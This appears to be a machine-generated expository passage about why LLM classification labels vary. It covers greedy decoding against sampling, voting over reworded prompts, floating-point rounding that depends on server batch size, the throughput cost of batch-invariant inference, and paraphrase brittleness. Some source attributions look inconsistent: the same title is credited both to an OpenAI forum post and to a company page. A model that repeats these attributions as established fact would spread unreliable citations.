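The total variation in the label hardly changes under greedy decoding, but all of it now comes from the wording. This is why Miller warns against lowering the temperature. A researcher using greedy decoding would correctly conclude that the review's label is very sensitive to wording with that decoder, while one who drew many samples per wording would correctly find a modest shift in the label's probability.

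*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes, for models that grade answers, dividing the variance of the score across equivalent versions of an answer by its variance when the model grades the same version repeatedly. A ratio above 1 means that wording adds variation beyond the noise from repeated grading. For the sampled labels in the table, the ratio would be 0.23/0.19, or about 1.2, with the noise averaged over the wordings. The ratio can't be calculated for greedy decoding because the denominator is zero.

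In modern chat models, the random draws may contribute much less than in this example. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that instruction tuning raised the gap between the two largest logits above 14, which makes the top token more than a million times as likely as the second at temperature 1. The paper estimates that it would take a temperature near 17 to undo the effect. It studied requests for random choices, and an ambiguous film review may well produce a smaller gap. But if the labels in GLUE had gaps this large, all ten samples would match the greedy answer, and voting could not have produced the reported gains.

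Another way to get different answers is to vary the instruction deliberately. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, used four versions of an instruction to ask models whether a text supports or opposes a claim. Two asked for a letter and two for a word, and two were long and two short. A program then combined the four answers by voting. The paper reports that rewording, voting and the models' own estimates of certainty typically raised accuracy and F1 by 2 to 8%. That range covers all three techniques, so it doesn't show how much voting alone contributed.

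### Why temperature 0 does not always repeat itself

Greedy answers can vary on a busy server because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on its order. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is so small relative to $10^{20}$ that it is lost to rounding. A model's logits depend on sums of thousands of numbers, where the same rounding changes only the last digits.

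A Thinking Machines Lab post quoted by Willison (2025) attributes differences between repeated runs to changes in server load, which alter the batch size. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, the batch size affects how the hardware divides a long sum into blocks. Different blocks give different subtotals, and rounding then gives slightly different logits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but a user can't control which batch a request joins. People also often blame the many processors on a graphics chip, which may finish their parts of a sum in a different order each time. Joshi and colleagues list this among the causes, but Thinking Machines Lab disagrees because a normal pass through a language model usually contains no operation in which this order matters.

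Rounding can reverse the order of two labels if their logits are close enough, and how close depends on the number format. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the software stores logits in this format, two labels whose logits are in that range and one step apart have probabilities of about 53% and 47%. A rounding difference of a step or two could reverse their order, but it could not overturn a label with a probability of 90%.

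Long answers have many more chances for such a reversal. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing between runs, a one-token label would change 0.1% of the time, but a 1,000-token answer would change in at least one token 63% of the time. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by a company that sells code-editing models, 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. Counts like this are weak evidence of how often labels change, because two long answers can differ in wording and still give the same label.

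*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) measures label variation more directly by repeating multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers, and it reports low consistency for small models. It also uses temperatures above zero, where random sampling adds to any variation caused by rounding.

Rounding is a minor source of error in a test of robustness. Suppose nine of the 872 SST-2 sentences are so close to a tie that each one's label is a coin flip on every run. The number of correct labels would then vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 sentences, or less than 0.2 percentage points (0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1). That is too small to explain the decoding gaps of 0.05 to 0.18 reported for GLUE.

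### What repeatable output costs

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which makes the calculation "batch-invariant". A stored random seed can't achieve this because it controls only the random draws, not the rounding. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the lab rewrote three kinds of operation in this way and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, but the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced the loss to about 34%.

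Making one request's output repeatable can also slow other users' requests. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handled eleven requests at once, only one of which needed repeatable output. The whole batch had to use the slower method, which cut total throughput by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second. *LLM-42* proposes letting the server generate tokens at normal speed, then checking the tokens of requests that need repeatable output and going back to correct any that differ. The slowdown then depends on how many requests need repeatable output. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) applies batch invariance to graphics-chip code written by AI agents.

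### Repeatable labels and reworded texts

A classifier that always gives the same label to the same text may still label a paraphrase differently, because the paraphrase is a different input. For example, suppose a program labels a review "positive" if it has an even number of letters and "negative" if it has an odd number. It gives the same label on every run and on every machine, but changing "The film is slow" to "The movie is slow" adds one letter and reverses the label.

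Batch-invariant arithmetic makes a language model's logits for a given text identical across repeated runs, but it does not bring the logits of two differently worded texts closer together.

In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) found that Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were less accurate on paraphrased science questions than on the originals, with decoding controlled and a fixed multiple-choice format. Part of such a drop could occur because the models had memorised the original questions. Making the models' arithmetic repeatable would not remove the drop.

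Repeatability makes robustness easier to measure. On an ordinary server, a researcher has to run the original texts twice to count the greedy labels that change without any rewording. With batch-invariant arithmetic, the two runs would be identical, so any label that changed after paraphrasing would have changed because of the new wording.
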